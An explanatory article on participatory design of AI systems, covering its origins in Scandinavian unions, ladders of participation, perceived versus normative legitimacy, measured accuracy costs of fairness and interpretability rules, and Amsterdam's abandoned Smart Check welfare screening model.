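# Participatory design of AI systems: community legitimacy and technical performance

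## What participatory design of AI means and how its results are measured

Participatory design of artificial intelligence (AI) gives the people affected by a system's decisions a part in designing it, and sometimes a vote on whether to build it. Many people in this affected community never use the software themselves. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, staff who take reports of possible child neglect see a statistical model's score when they decide which families to investigate. The parents and children affected by those decisions don't use the model. Supporters of participation argue that involving parents would earn their trust and improve the model's fit, meaning how well it serves the purpose and circumstances of the families it scores. Critics reply that participation slows development and makes the predictions less accurate.

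The word "participation" is used for processes that give people very different amounts of power. A county that surveys parents about an AI model and then makes the decision itself has run a consultation. Parents have decision power if they can settle a question about the model, such as what it predicts. Much of the disagreement about whether participation works is about which of these took place.

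### From print shops to machine learning

Participatory design began in Scandinavian workplaces as a project of trade unions. *Designing Democracy* (Lundin, 2005) tells the history of its best-known case, UTOPIA, which ran from 1981 to 1986. Computers were transforming typesetting and page make-up, and many printers were losing their jobs. The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union started the project with researchers in Stockholm and Aarhus. According to the later book version of *Designing Democracy*, they took inspiration from the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard, who had worked with Norway's metalworkers' union in the early 1970s.

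The union reasoned that it was too late to bargain over a machine once the employer had bought it, because the machine's design already limited what kind of work was possible. So the printers set out to specify their own technology. They had no working system to try, so they used wooden computer mice, a cardboard laser printer and paper menus, as Bødker, Ehn and colleagues describe in *Co-operative Design*. By laying out real pages on this dummy equipment, the printers found out what they needed and could state it concretely. In 1983 the project published requirement specifications, which unions took into collective bargaining. A 1976 Swedish act helped by giving employees a right to take part in company decisions.

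Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that participation in UTOPIA mattered because the union had power that did not depend on the employer's goodwill. In their account, North American researchers later adopted the workshops and prototypes without that independent power. Bødker and colleagues, who worked on UTOPIA, conceded part of this in 2000, writing of themselves, "We have become more of designers than of politicians." They also record that union strength had not been enough in the early 1980s, when management opposed the changes that unions proposed and the work itself did not become much more rewarding.

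American makers of office technology, meanwhile, brought users into design to improve products and cut costs, whether or not the users benefited, according to *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022). AI researchers adopted participation late, and at first used it as a source of labour. To build ImageNet, a collection of roughly 14 million labelled pictures, researchers hired more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries to check the images, but gave them no power over decisions. Calls for something closer to the Scandinavian model grew after researchers documented harm from algorithms in courts, hospitals and hiring.

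### Arnstein's ladder and Fung's three questions

The most cited scale of participation, *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), has eight rungs. Sherry Arnstein based it on what she had seen as an adviser to the US government on citizen participation in its programmes for poor neighbourhoods. The bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, are ways of managing people under the name of involving them. She called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism because residents may hear and speak, and under placation even sit on a board, but officials keep the right to decide. Residents first gain real power at the sixth rung, partnership, where they can negotiate. The seventh rung is delegated power, and the eighth is citizen control.

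Arnstein objected to consultation because it carries no assurance that anyone will act on what people say. At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, officials asked a hostile crowd to vote by show of hands on each part of a plan that residents had not helped to write, beginning with whether they favoured a health clinic. But her essay also describes a case in which consultation changed the outcome. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents who bought from expensive local shops needed consumer education. Residents explained that the shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to create credit institutions instead. Arnstein knew that the ladder was crude, and noted that neither residents nor officials are a single bloc and that real programmes might need 150 rungs.

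The political scientist Fung (2006) argued in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* that the ladder has a deeper flaw. It mixes a measure of how much influence people have with a judgment that more is better, though in some settings the public's right role is to advise. He replaced the ladder with three questions.

- Who takes part? A meeting may be open to everyone, which tends to favour the wealthy and well educated. Organisers can also recruit among people who usually stay away, draw names at random, or work with volunteers or paid representatives who speak for others.
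- How do they communicate and decide? People may only listen, or state the views they came with. They may also study a question and revise their views, bargain, or reason their way towards agreement.
- What authority do they have? At the low end participants gain some education and nothing else changes. They may sway public opinion, advise officials, govern jointly with them, or decide outright.

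The answers vary independently, which a ladder cannot show. In a civic assembly, organisers pick residents by lottery to study an issue and make recommendations. Such assemblies are strong on the first two questions and often weak on the third. Fung thought this acceptable where officials have lost touch with public opinion. Where decision-makers benefit from an unfair arrangement, he argued, they will ignore advice, and only giving participants direct authority helps. His example is Porto Alegre in Brazil, which handed part of its budget to open neighbourhood assemblies in 1989. The share of neighbourhoods with running water then rose from 75 to 98 percent, though this before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of the assemblies.

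AI projects also differ on Fung's first question, who participates. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, traces these differences to separate traditions. Community-based research starts with the people most exposed to harm, participatory design as technology companies now practise it starts with users, and deliberative democracy starts with a random sample of the public. Young favours the people most exposed, and warns that a general sample can dilute their concerns with the opinions of people who have little at stake.

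### The choices in building a predictive system

Building a predictive system involves a series of choices, and a community can take part in any of them. In a hypothetical case, a city wants a model to find dangerous rented flats so that its inspectors can visit those first. The inspectors will use the model, and the affected community is the tenants and landlords.

- The decision to build comes first. Tenants might prefer more inspectors to a model, or no model, as a panel representing welfare recipients in Amsterdam did when it advised the city to stop a screening model.
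- Next comes the target, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The city cares about danger, which no database contains, so it needs a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the thing people care about. Complaints are one candidate. Tenants may know that neighbours who fear eviction never complain, in which case the model would learn to overlook their flats.
- The data raise questions of their own: which records the builders may use, who controls them, and whether facts such as a tenant's nationality or debts are off limits.
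- The objective is the quantity, or weighted mix of quantities, that the algorithm is built to maximise. Somebody has to set the weight of a child's bedroom with mould against that of a broken fire exit.
- The threshold is the score above which the model flags a flat. A low threshold catches more hazards and sends inspectors on more wasted visits.
- In testing, somebody decides which errors matter, for which groups of people, and how good is good enough.
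- Oversight continues for as long as the model runs. Residents may have a right to appeal, to see how the model performs, to approve changes to it or to switch it off.

Early choices constrain later ones. Tenants who join when the threshold is being set can trade one kind of error against another, but they cannot change a target that leaves their building out. Pandey and Saxena make a similar complaint about Allegheny County, where they argue that purchasing and design decisions had settled the important questions before any community engagement began.

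### Precision, recall and false positives

Suppose the city tests its model on 1,000 flats, and inspectors visit all of them to see how it did.

| | Inspectors recorded a serious hazard | Inspectors recorded none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flagged the flat | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Model did not flag it | 40 | 840 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 60 flats in the top row where inspectors found nothing are false positives, cases that the system flagged wrongly. Precision is the share of flagged cases that were real: 60 of 120, or 50 percent. Recall is the share of real cases that the system flagged: 60 of 100, or 60 percent. The overall share of correct answers is 90 percent, from 60 hits and 840 flats correctly left unflagged. A model that never flagged anything would also be right 900 times in 1,000, so a high share of correct answers does not show that a model can find real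 cases.

Raising precision usually lowers recall. If the city raises the threshold, the model might flag only 60 flats, 42 of them with hazards. Precision would rise to 70 percent and recall would drop to 42 percent. No formula can determine which threshold is better, because that depends on how bad a wasted visit is compared with a missed hazard, and tenants and landlords will probably disagree about that. The trade-off matters far more in child welfare, where a false positive can send an investigator to a family's door.

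All these figures are forms of measured accuracy, meaning how well a system predicts the recorded outcome it is scored against. If tenants persuade the city to predict illness caused by damp instead of inspectors' findings, the two middle columns of the table will measure something different, and the new model's precision will no longer be comparable with the old one's. The new model could score lower and still fit tenants' needs better. Readers can therefore conclude little from a report that participation reduced accuracy until they know whether the predicted outcome stayed the same.

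### Perceived and normative legitimacy

An agency may have no right to use a model on people even if the model predicts well. People arguing about that right mix up two ideas, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates. The first comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who held that a regime is legitimate when the people under it believe in its authority. Applied to AI, this is perceived legitimacy, people's belief that a system, or the body running it, has the right to decide. The second, normative legitimacy, is whether that right exists, judged by a standard such as democratic authorisation, regardless of what people believe.

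Researchers can measure perceived legitimacy through surveys, interviews and behaviour. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), a study of how people judge different ways of policing social media posts, borrowed its measure from research on courts. It also drew on the work of the psychologist Tom Tyler, who argues that fair procedure, sound decisions, decent treatment and trust in an authority's motives raise perceived legitimacy, and that people who see an authority as legitimate comply and cooperate more. Supporters of participation rely on this mechanism when they say that a fair process will win acceptance for a system.

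A survey can measure whether people believe an institution has the right to make a decision, but it cannot establish whether the institution has that right. Birhane and colleagues describe how British colonial governments in Africa in the 1920s ruled through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from the chiefs' participation. Conversely, an elected council can lawfully authorise a system that most residents distrust. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) criticises writers on algorithms for often leaving it unclear whether they are reporting people's beliefs, confusing belief with right, or claiming that legitimacy is only a matter of belief. This confusion matters most in participation washing, where an organisation presents a system as community-approved although the community could not change it. Such a process might well raise perceived legitimacy, at least until people find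 out.

Public agencies have usually relied on simple measures, which Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025) list in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*: how many people came, how diverse they were, and how much they said they trusted the technology. Some cities have begun to document which plans changed because of what residents said. This is a better measure of influence, though the documented changes may not be ones that residents cared about. Saxena and colleagues, who support participatory methods, saw "limited evidence" that these methods lead to responsible AI.

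### How much power participants hold

Published projects suggest that participants seldom decide much. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system, and drew on interviews with 12 of their authors. It placed each project on a spectrum that runs from consulting participants to including them, collaborating with them and letting them own the process. Most projects were at the consulting end. All 80 let participants shape the user interface. Eight involved them in setting the system's scope and purpose, and eight let them influence the model, for example its inputs, objective or thresholds. None let participants rule out AI, partly because the sample included only projects that had been described as AI projects from the start.

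Contact was also brief. Of the 68 projects that gathered people's preferences or values, 57 did so only once, and in 74 of the 80 projects the leaders picked the participants. The interviews suggest that this was due more to a lack of time and money than to bad faith. "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," one industry researcher told Delgado and colleagues, adding that two hours were better than nothing. The people a system makes decisions about may also be less likely to take part than the people who use those decisions. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a study of how participatory projects recruit, lists 14 papers that involved the first group and 24 that involved the second.

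*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a newer count, catalogues 131 participatory AI projects. It classifies 39 as community-led, 26 as co-design, 22 as participatory governance, only 6 as public consultation, and 3 as co-governance, in which a community shares formal control. Participants helped formulate the problem in 85 projects, close to two thirds, whereas Delgado and colleagues found participants shaping scope and purpose in a tenth of theirs.

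Most of the gap comes from different inclusion criteria. Delgado and colleagues included academic papers that described participatory techniques, however limited the participation. Mushkani required public documentation of how affected people or frontline workers could influence decisions, and excluded projects that only tested a product on users. His atlas therefore cannot show how common participation without influence is. Mushkani states that the atlas is not a census. He searched mainly in English and German, half the entries come from North America and Europe, and the coding relies on public documents, which may describe projects too favourably. He also limited the atlas to participation for AI, meaning arrangements that shape an AI system, and excluded AI for participation, such as software that translates or supports a town meeting, unless people had a say in how the software worked.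 For example, a city could use AI to summarise residents' comments on a new park without giving them any say in how the AI works.

Both counts show little participation in work on the model itself. Mushkani found participation in model training in 16 of 131 projects and in model development in 9, while Delgado and colleagues found participation in work on the model in 8 of 80. Some of this may be by choice, since people with jobs and children have little reason to spend their free time on loss functions. But developers also set objectives and thresholds at this stage, and these determine how many families or tenants a system wrongly flags.

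## When community choices lower measured accuracy and when they do not

A short proof supports critics who say that participation lowers accuracy, but it holds only for one metric and one set of records, and it doesn't establish how large the loss is. Measured losses range from nothing detectable to about 16 percentage points, though part of that largest figure may have another cause. In most of these studies, researchers imposed a rule that a community might have chosen and measured the resulting loss in accuracy, so the results don't show what residents would have asked for.

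### Why a smaller set of models cannot score higher

Suppose a designer trains every model in some large set and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors on a given dataset. Residents then adopt a rule. They might forbid a variable, require equal error rates for different groups, or insist on a model that a caseworker can read. Each rule removes some models from the set. Every model that survives was in the original set too, so the designer has already considered it and found that it did no better than the winner. If H is the full set and R is the part that the rule permits, then:

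lowest error in H ≤ lowest error in R

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) made this argument for interpretable models in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. Because researchers disagree about what makes a model interpretable, the paper assumes only that somebody can sort models into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The inequality requires only that the acceptable models, R, be a subset of H, so it applies equally to a ban on using a variable or a rule requiring equal error rates.

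The inequality allows a tie, so the rule does not lower measured accuracy if the best model already obeys it or if some permitted model does equally well. The proof also depends on four assumptions, any of which can fail: the metric captures what people want, the set of models and data stays fixed, the designer found the best model, and scores on old records carry over to new cases.

### An invented example: checking benefit applications

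The following numbers are invented. A city receives 1,000 benefit applications, and caseworkers later record errors in 100 of them. Model A uses the applicant's age. Residents object, so the city also trains model B without age. Each model flags 120 applications for review.

| | Model A (uses age) | Model B (drops age) |
|---|---|---|
| Applications flagged | 120 | 120 |
| Recorded errors found, out of 100 | 60 | 54 |
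| Precision | 50% | 45% |
| Recall | 60% | 54% |
| Serious errors found, out of 50 | 30 | 32 |
| Recall for serious errors | 60% | 64% |

Model A performs better on recorded errors. Model B, which leaves out age, has precision five points lower and recall six points lower, and it sends six more applicants for unnecessary checks. But residents who read through the 100 errors consider only 50 of them serious. The rest are things like a missing signature. Model B finds 32 of the serious errors and model A finds 30, so model B performs better on that measure.

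This result does not show that dropping age improved the model. A gap of two cases in 50 could easily be luck, and neither model was built to find serious errors. If the city trained new models for that purpose and allowed age, the proof would apply again, and the best of them would find at least 32. The residents have made two choices, one about what counts as an error and one about age, and the city can measure how much the ban on age lowers accuracy only after settling the first. Residents also need to define "serious" before they see the scores, since otherwise anyone could pick the definition under which their preferred model scores best.

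Arguments over what to count can be much harder to settle than this one. In Allegheny County, for example, people dispute what a child welfare model should predict.

### Added data, better models and new cases

Participation can also enlarge the set of models designers can choose from. If tenants tell a city which landlords ignore repair requests, and the city records it, designers can build models that were impossible before. The best available model will then be at least as accurate as the previous best on the same records.

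American property tax shows how large this effect can be, although researchers, not residents, chose which data to add. County assessors estimate what each home would sell for and tax it on that basis. Many have little data, so their estimates tend to be too close to the average. As a result, owners of cheap homes pay too much and owners of expensive homes too little. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) used 26 million sales to test whether better data would help. For each of 2,059 counties, they compared a model that used three facts about each property with one that used up to 12 more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. In a second test, they added neighbourhood data from the census to existing assessments in 1,619 counties. Both measures changed significantly in 238 counties, and both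 improved in 229 of them.

These results depend on a weak starting point. In a 2019 survey, only 16 percent of assessors' offices used statistical valuation models, and Smith and colleagues warn that an agency already close to the best achievable performance might face a trade-off. They also describe how one form of public involvement, homeowners' appeals against valuations, made assessments more accurate but less fair. Successful appeals correct real errors, but mostly for rich homeowners. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth.

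Sometimes the designer has not found the best model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reports that when researchers retrain a model repeatedly on different samples, the gap between groups' selection rates often varies far more than accuracy does. A city could then get a fairer model of similar accuracy by training several and choosing among them. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) tested one such search, which keeps the model with the smallest gap out of 100. On a standard income dataset, the improvement held up on unseen data. However, the search sometimes rejected models that later turned out to have smaller gaps than the one it kept.

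Dziugaite and colleagues split a model's error on new cases into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the set the designer can choose from, and restricting that set can only raise this error or leave it unchanged. Estimation error is the extra error that arises because the designer has limited data and picks a model that fits quirks of the sample. A restriction often reduces estimation error because a less flexible set has fewer ways to fit those quirks.

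The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, d, the largest number of cases that models in the set could label in every possible way. With high probability, the worst gap between error on the training data and error on new cases is at most roughly proportional to √(d/m), where m is the number of training examples. When m is far larger than d, as it may be for a national tax office, the gap is small and restricting the set gains little. When data are scarce, as in a small town with a few hundred records, a simpler model may be more accurate on new cases even though it was less accurate on the training data.

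### The cost of equalising results between groups

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) measured how much accuracy a model loses when it must have equal recall, meaning that it finds people in need equally often in different groups. The study covered four settings where a programme can help or inspect only a limited number of cases. Three came from work with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from a site where teachers raise money for their classrooms.

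| Setting | What the model predicts | Groups compared | p-value for the change in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year, among people with past mental health needs | Race and ethnicity | 0.84 |
| San Jose, California | Serious violation at a rental property | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods | 0.47 |
| San Salvador, El Salvador | Pupil dropping out of school | Pupils old for their grade and others | 0.71 |
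| DonorsChoose, United States | Classroom project missing its funding goal | Poorer and richer schools | 0.83 |

Their method changes who makes the list without changing the model. They rank the people in each group by score and calculate, at each position, what share of the group's true cases the programme would have reached by selecting everyone down to that point. They then merge the rankings in order of that share until the list is full, which determines how many places each group gets. To test whether the result would last, they set each group's number of places using one cohort and measured performance on a later one.

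Without the adjustment, the models' recall was much higher for some groups than for others. In Johnson County, it was 40 to 100 percent higher for white people than for Black people. The adjustment made recall nearly equal for the two groups, and precision changed by at most one percentage point in each of the four settings. The p-values in the table give the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real difference. High p-values alone would be weak evidence that precision was unaffected, since some settings had few cohorts to test on, but a change of at most one point is small whatever its p-value.

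Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that accuracy barely falls because the adjustment only swaps people near the cut-off, replacing the last few from one group with the next few from another. When the list is short, people on both sides of the cut-off are at high risk, so the number of correct picks hardly changes. By the same reasoning, they expect accuracy to fall more where a programme selects people far down the ranking, or where the data predict much worse for one group than for another. Their results cover programmes that mostly offer help, and provide little evidence about punitive uses, where false positives matter more.

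*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) reports larger losses. Narla used software that sets a separate threshold for each group so that the model gives positive predictions at nearly the same rate in all of them, a rule known as demographic parity. When predicting bar exam passage from law school records, a gradient boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees, fell from 91.0 to 75.1 percent correct. A random forest, which averages many trees, lost one point and closed the gap between groups by about as much as the gradient boosting model did. The loss was 7 to 13 points on health survey data and 3.5 points or less on criminal justice and income data.

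The adjusted models in these tests added a fairness rule and also replaced the default threshold with thresholds chosen to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that a model gets right. Maximising balanced accuracy can lower the overall share of correct answers even without a fairness rule, and Narla did not run the comparison that would separate the two effects. The 16-point drop therefore shows that the loss of accuracy isn't always negligible, but it can't be compared with the one-point limit in the four public programmes, which concerned a different rule and a different metric.

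If a community asks for equal rates of predicted default, poor borrowers may end up being marked as bad risks much more often, as happened in Narla's loan data. Before the adjustment, one model predicted default for people in the poorest income quarter almost three times as often as for people in the richest. It predicted default for under 4 percent of borrowers overall, while the true default rate was 20 percent. Afterwards, it predicted default for about 40 percent of borrowers in every quarter. The software also widened the gap in three of the four cases where it had been very small.

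Accuracy also depends on how much weight people give to fairness. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) varied this weight during training and found that accuracy stayed fairly stable at small and moderate weights, then dropped visibly as the weight grew. On a credit dataset of only 1,000 people, the pattern was erratic. A single figure for the accuracy lost to fairness would leave out most of this variation.

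### The cost of leaving variables out

People who write their own fairness rules often start by choosing which variables a model may use. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), 12 participants wrote 18 criteria about how a model should reach its decisions, and 10 of them named variables to exclude. One participant barred gender, foreign-worker status and a telephone field, the last of which no discrimination law protects. Amsterdam also removed variables from its welfare screening model.

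In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues estimated how much such exclusions reduce accuracy. They recruited 200 American online workers for each of two datasets: records of Florida defendants, used to predict who would reoffend, and records of New York police stops, used to predict who was carrying an illegal weapon. The workers judged each variable, and the researchers scored a model by the share of workers who accepted every variable it used. A single unpopular variable is enough to make that score low. Adding a second may lower it only slightly more, because many of the people who object to the second have already objected to the first.

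The researchers then searched for the most accurate combination of variables at each level of acceptance. As the proof predicts, some loss of accuracy was "unavoidable" on both real-world datasets, although models with high acceptance also tended to treat groups more equally.

The workers answered each question three times: with no further information, assuming the variable made predictions more accurate, and assuming it produced more false alarms for one group. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues turned the second and third answers into separate scores because they expected people to change their minds. That expectation seems right, and it suggests that residents should see how a variable affects the results before they vote on it. The workers were not the affected community, and the researchers don't claim that the workers were the right people to ask.

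### The cost of readable models, and two citizens' juries

A community may want a model whose reasoning it can follow. Studies of tabular records, like those public agencies hold, usually find that such models are only slightly less accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and another on 16 drug-research tasks that found a limited loss of accuracy. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) rebuilt the last stage of an opaque model so that each prediction became a weighted average of past cases, with visible weights. On 55 datasets, the rebuilt model was right 82.88 percent of the time, within 0.2 percent of the original. A tenant scored by such a model could see which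 past cases drove the score, but probably not why the model treated them as similar, so it explains less than a page of rules would.

Readable models can take longer to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train. Dziugaite and colleagues give an extreme example from theory. Suppose a rule must consist of three lists of conditions, and a case qualifies if it meets every condition on at least one list. People can read such a rule easily, but computer scientists believe no efficient method can find a good one in general. An efficient method does exist if the designer may write the same rule in a longer, more obscure form.

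*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries that considered whether to accept a large loss of accuracy in exchange for explanations. The juries met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019, for five days each. The organisers chose 18 members for each jury to resemble the population of England and paid them £500 each. The jurors heard expert witnesses and then voted on three imaginary systems. System A explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation. System C was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

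| Scenario | A: full explanation | B: partial explanation | C: no explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical scenarios, jurors thought about lives saved and organs wasted. One group compared a kidney offer to a lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In recruitment, they doubted that there was a single best candidate and thought rejected applicants could learn from an explanation. In criminal justice, they wanted offenders to know what to change, and many distrusted the records. One juror raised the objection to poor proxies, writing that accuracy mattered less "because the data [are] so subjective anyway". The juries agreed closely except on recruitment, where Manchester's jury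 split evenly between the three systems and 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose B.

The choice of witnesses may partly explain the large difference between the medical sessions and the others. Witnesses in the medical sessions included a patient waiting for a kidney and a stroke support worker, who spoke for people the decisions would affect. In the other sessions, their places were taken by recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the system. The organisers also chose accuracy levels that made the choices clear, and van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a trade-off that may not exist in real problems. Survey participants in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* also put accuracy first when the two conflicted, but they too had read that more accurate systems are often harder to explain. The measured loss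 of accuracy from using a readable model is usually small, so a city that asks residents to choose without first testing one might be asking them to make an unnecessary sacrifice.

The juries were only consulted. Their votes informed guidance by the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute on explaining AI decisions, but they decided nothing about any actual system.

### Optimising for several stakeholders at once

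All the rules so far restrict a model that predicts one thing. In 2025 Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, in *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making*, proposed building disagreement into the calculation. Their main example is a lender that can grant a loan, grant a smaller one or refuse. A model first predicts how likely the applicant is to repay in full, in part or not at all under each action. A separate function for each stakeholder (the bank, the applicant and a regulator) gives every combination of action and outcome a value between 0 and 1. Weighting those values by the predicted probabilities gives each party's expected reward:

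expected reward of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of outcome × value to that party)

A compromise rule then picks the action. The simplest, maximin, chooses the action whose worst-off party does best. In an invented example, a full loan is worth 0.3 to the bank, 0.9 to the applicant and 0.6 to the regulator, a smaller loan is worth 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, and a refusal is worth 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, so maximin picks the smaller loan. The Nash bargaining rule multiplies the parties' gains over their fallback positions and picks the action with the largest product. Vineis and colleagues tested five such rules on real loan records and on data from a trial of home visits to infants, and compared them with strategies that follow predictions alone or serve a single party.

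They write that their framework outperforms purely predictive baselines "across multiple metrics", but accuracy was generally not one of them. In the lending results, the baselines tended to be most accurate, while the compromise rules did better on equal treatment of groups and on the variety of actions they recommended. The conflict between performance and fairness intensified when the researchers made the parties more self-interested. A better predictor or more data raised accuracy and profit for the strategies with a single aim, but did not clearly change how the compromise rules compared with them.

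The framework chooses the strategy with the highest weighted total of the metrics the user selects. Purely predictive strategies are among the candidates, so the chosen strategy can't score below them on that total, at least on the data used to choose it. The reasoning is similar to the smaller-set proof, since adding candidates can't lower the best score, and it holds whether or not the metrics are any good. Before adding up the metrics, the framework rescales each one so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1. If candidates' accuracy ranged only from 80 to 82 percent, that two-point difference would count as much, at equal weights, as a 40-point range on another metric.

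No bank, borrower, regulator or parent took part. The researchers wrote the value functions themselves from rules of thumb about what each party wants, and added random noise. *Beyond Predictions* (2025), the longer version of the paper, describes the regulator's values as a balance between financial stability and credit for vulnerable applicants, but someone has to choose that balance. The experiments show that a computer can apply such compromises once someone has specified them. A real lender would still have to find out what borrowers value and settle who sets the weights.

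## Advice to stop a system: Amsterdam's welfare screening model

In March 2022, a council representing Amsterdam's welfare recipients advised the city to stop work on Smart Check, a model that would select benefit applications for investigation. The city dropped some of the variables the council had criticised and continued. It tested the model on real applicants in 2023 and ended the project that November, when it could not rule out that the model discriminated. Much of the council's advice concerned rights and proportionality, and a more accurate model would not have resolved those objections, so the test's outcome alone does not show that the council was right.

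### A model to replace the first check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for social assistance, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or turn up at the applicant's home. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases, according to figures from a city policy adviser reported in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three newsrooms.

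The city began designing Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch) in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first check. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those it did. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 residents spared from debt collection. Officials also wanted to avoid repeating the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over it in 2021.

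Partly for that reason, the city chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable type of model that calculates a score mainly by adding a separate contribution from each variable. The version it tested used 15 variables, including earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's official entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit.

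The model was trained to predict whether city staff would judge a case "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. If staff had applied it more readily to migrants, the model would learn to do the same.

### The council's objections

The Participation Council consisted of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups, who advised the city on work and income whether or not it had asked. The city consulted the council on Smart Check but gave it no vote. Staff presented the model to the council in late 2021, explaining its purpose, its data and a first analysis of bias, and two more meetings followed.

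Open Research Amsterdam, which hosts the city's account of the project, lists three concerns in the council's advice. Members thought it discriminatory to treat age and other variables as signs of risk. They thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data to catch a small number of irregular applications. They also objected more broadly to the city using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. In their letter, they put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3 percent and wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

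The designers could fix only the first of these problems. They removed age and other contested variables, and took more care to show they were using personal data responsibly. Leaving out variables can lower measured accuracy, but neither Open Research Amsterdam nor the journalists compare the model with and without them, so the effect of this concession on accuracy is unknown.

The council stopped engaging with the project after six months. "We distrusted it from the start," Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told the reporters. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have approved it, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. The argument about proportionality doesn't depend on anyone's emotions, though he may be right about some members. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting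 firm Deloitte all approved the project.

The complaint about democratic control was well founded. Members of the elected city council first heard about Smart Check in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the live pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said councillors were "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

### What the city counted as fair

In May 2022, the city ran its first model on about 11 months of recent applications. Investigators rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which public agencies rarely do. They were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

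Whether a model counts as biased depends on which errors one compares. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical companion to the investigation, gives four measures for the city's original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
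| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share flagged among applicants who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model flagged about 346 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, of whom 137 needed no investigation. It flagged about 530 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, and 177 of those flags were wrong. A flag on a non-Dutch applicant was therefore more likely to be correct, but non-Dutch applicants received more mistaken flags per 1,000 because the model flagged so many more of them. The model was biased against Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate (the share of flags that are wrong) and against non-Dutch applicants by the other three measures.

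The city chose to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and that groups should bear this burden equally. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that metric too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

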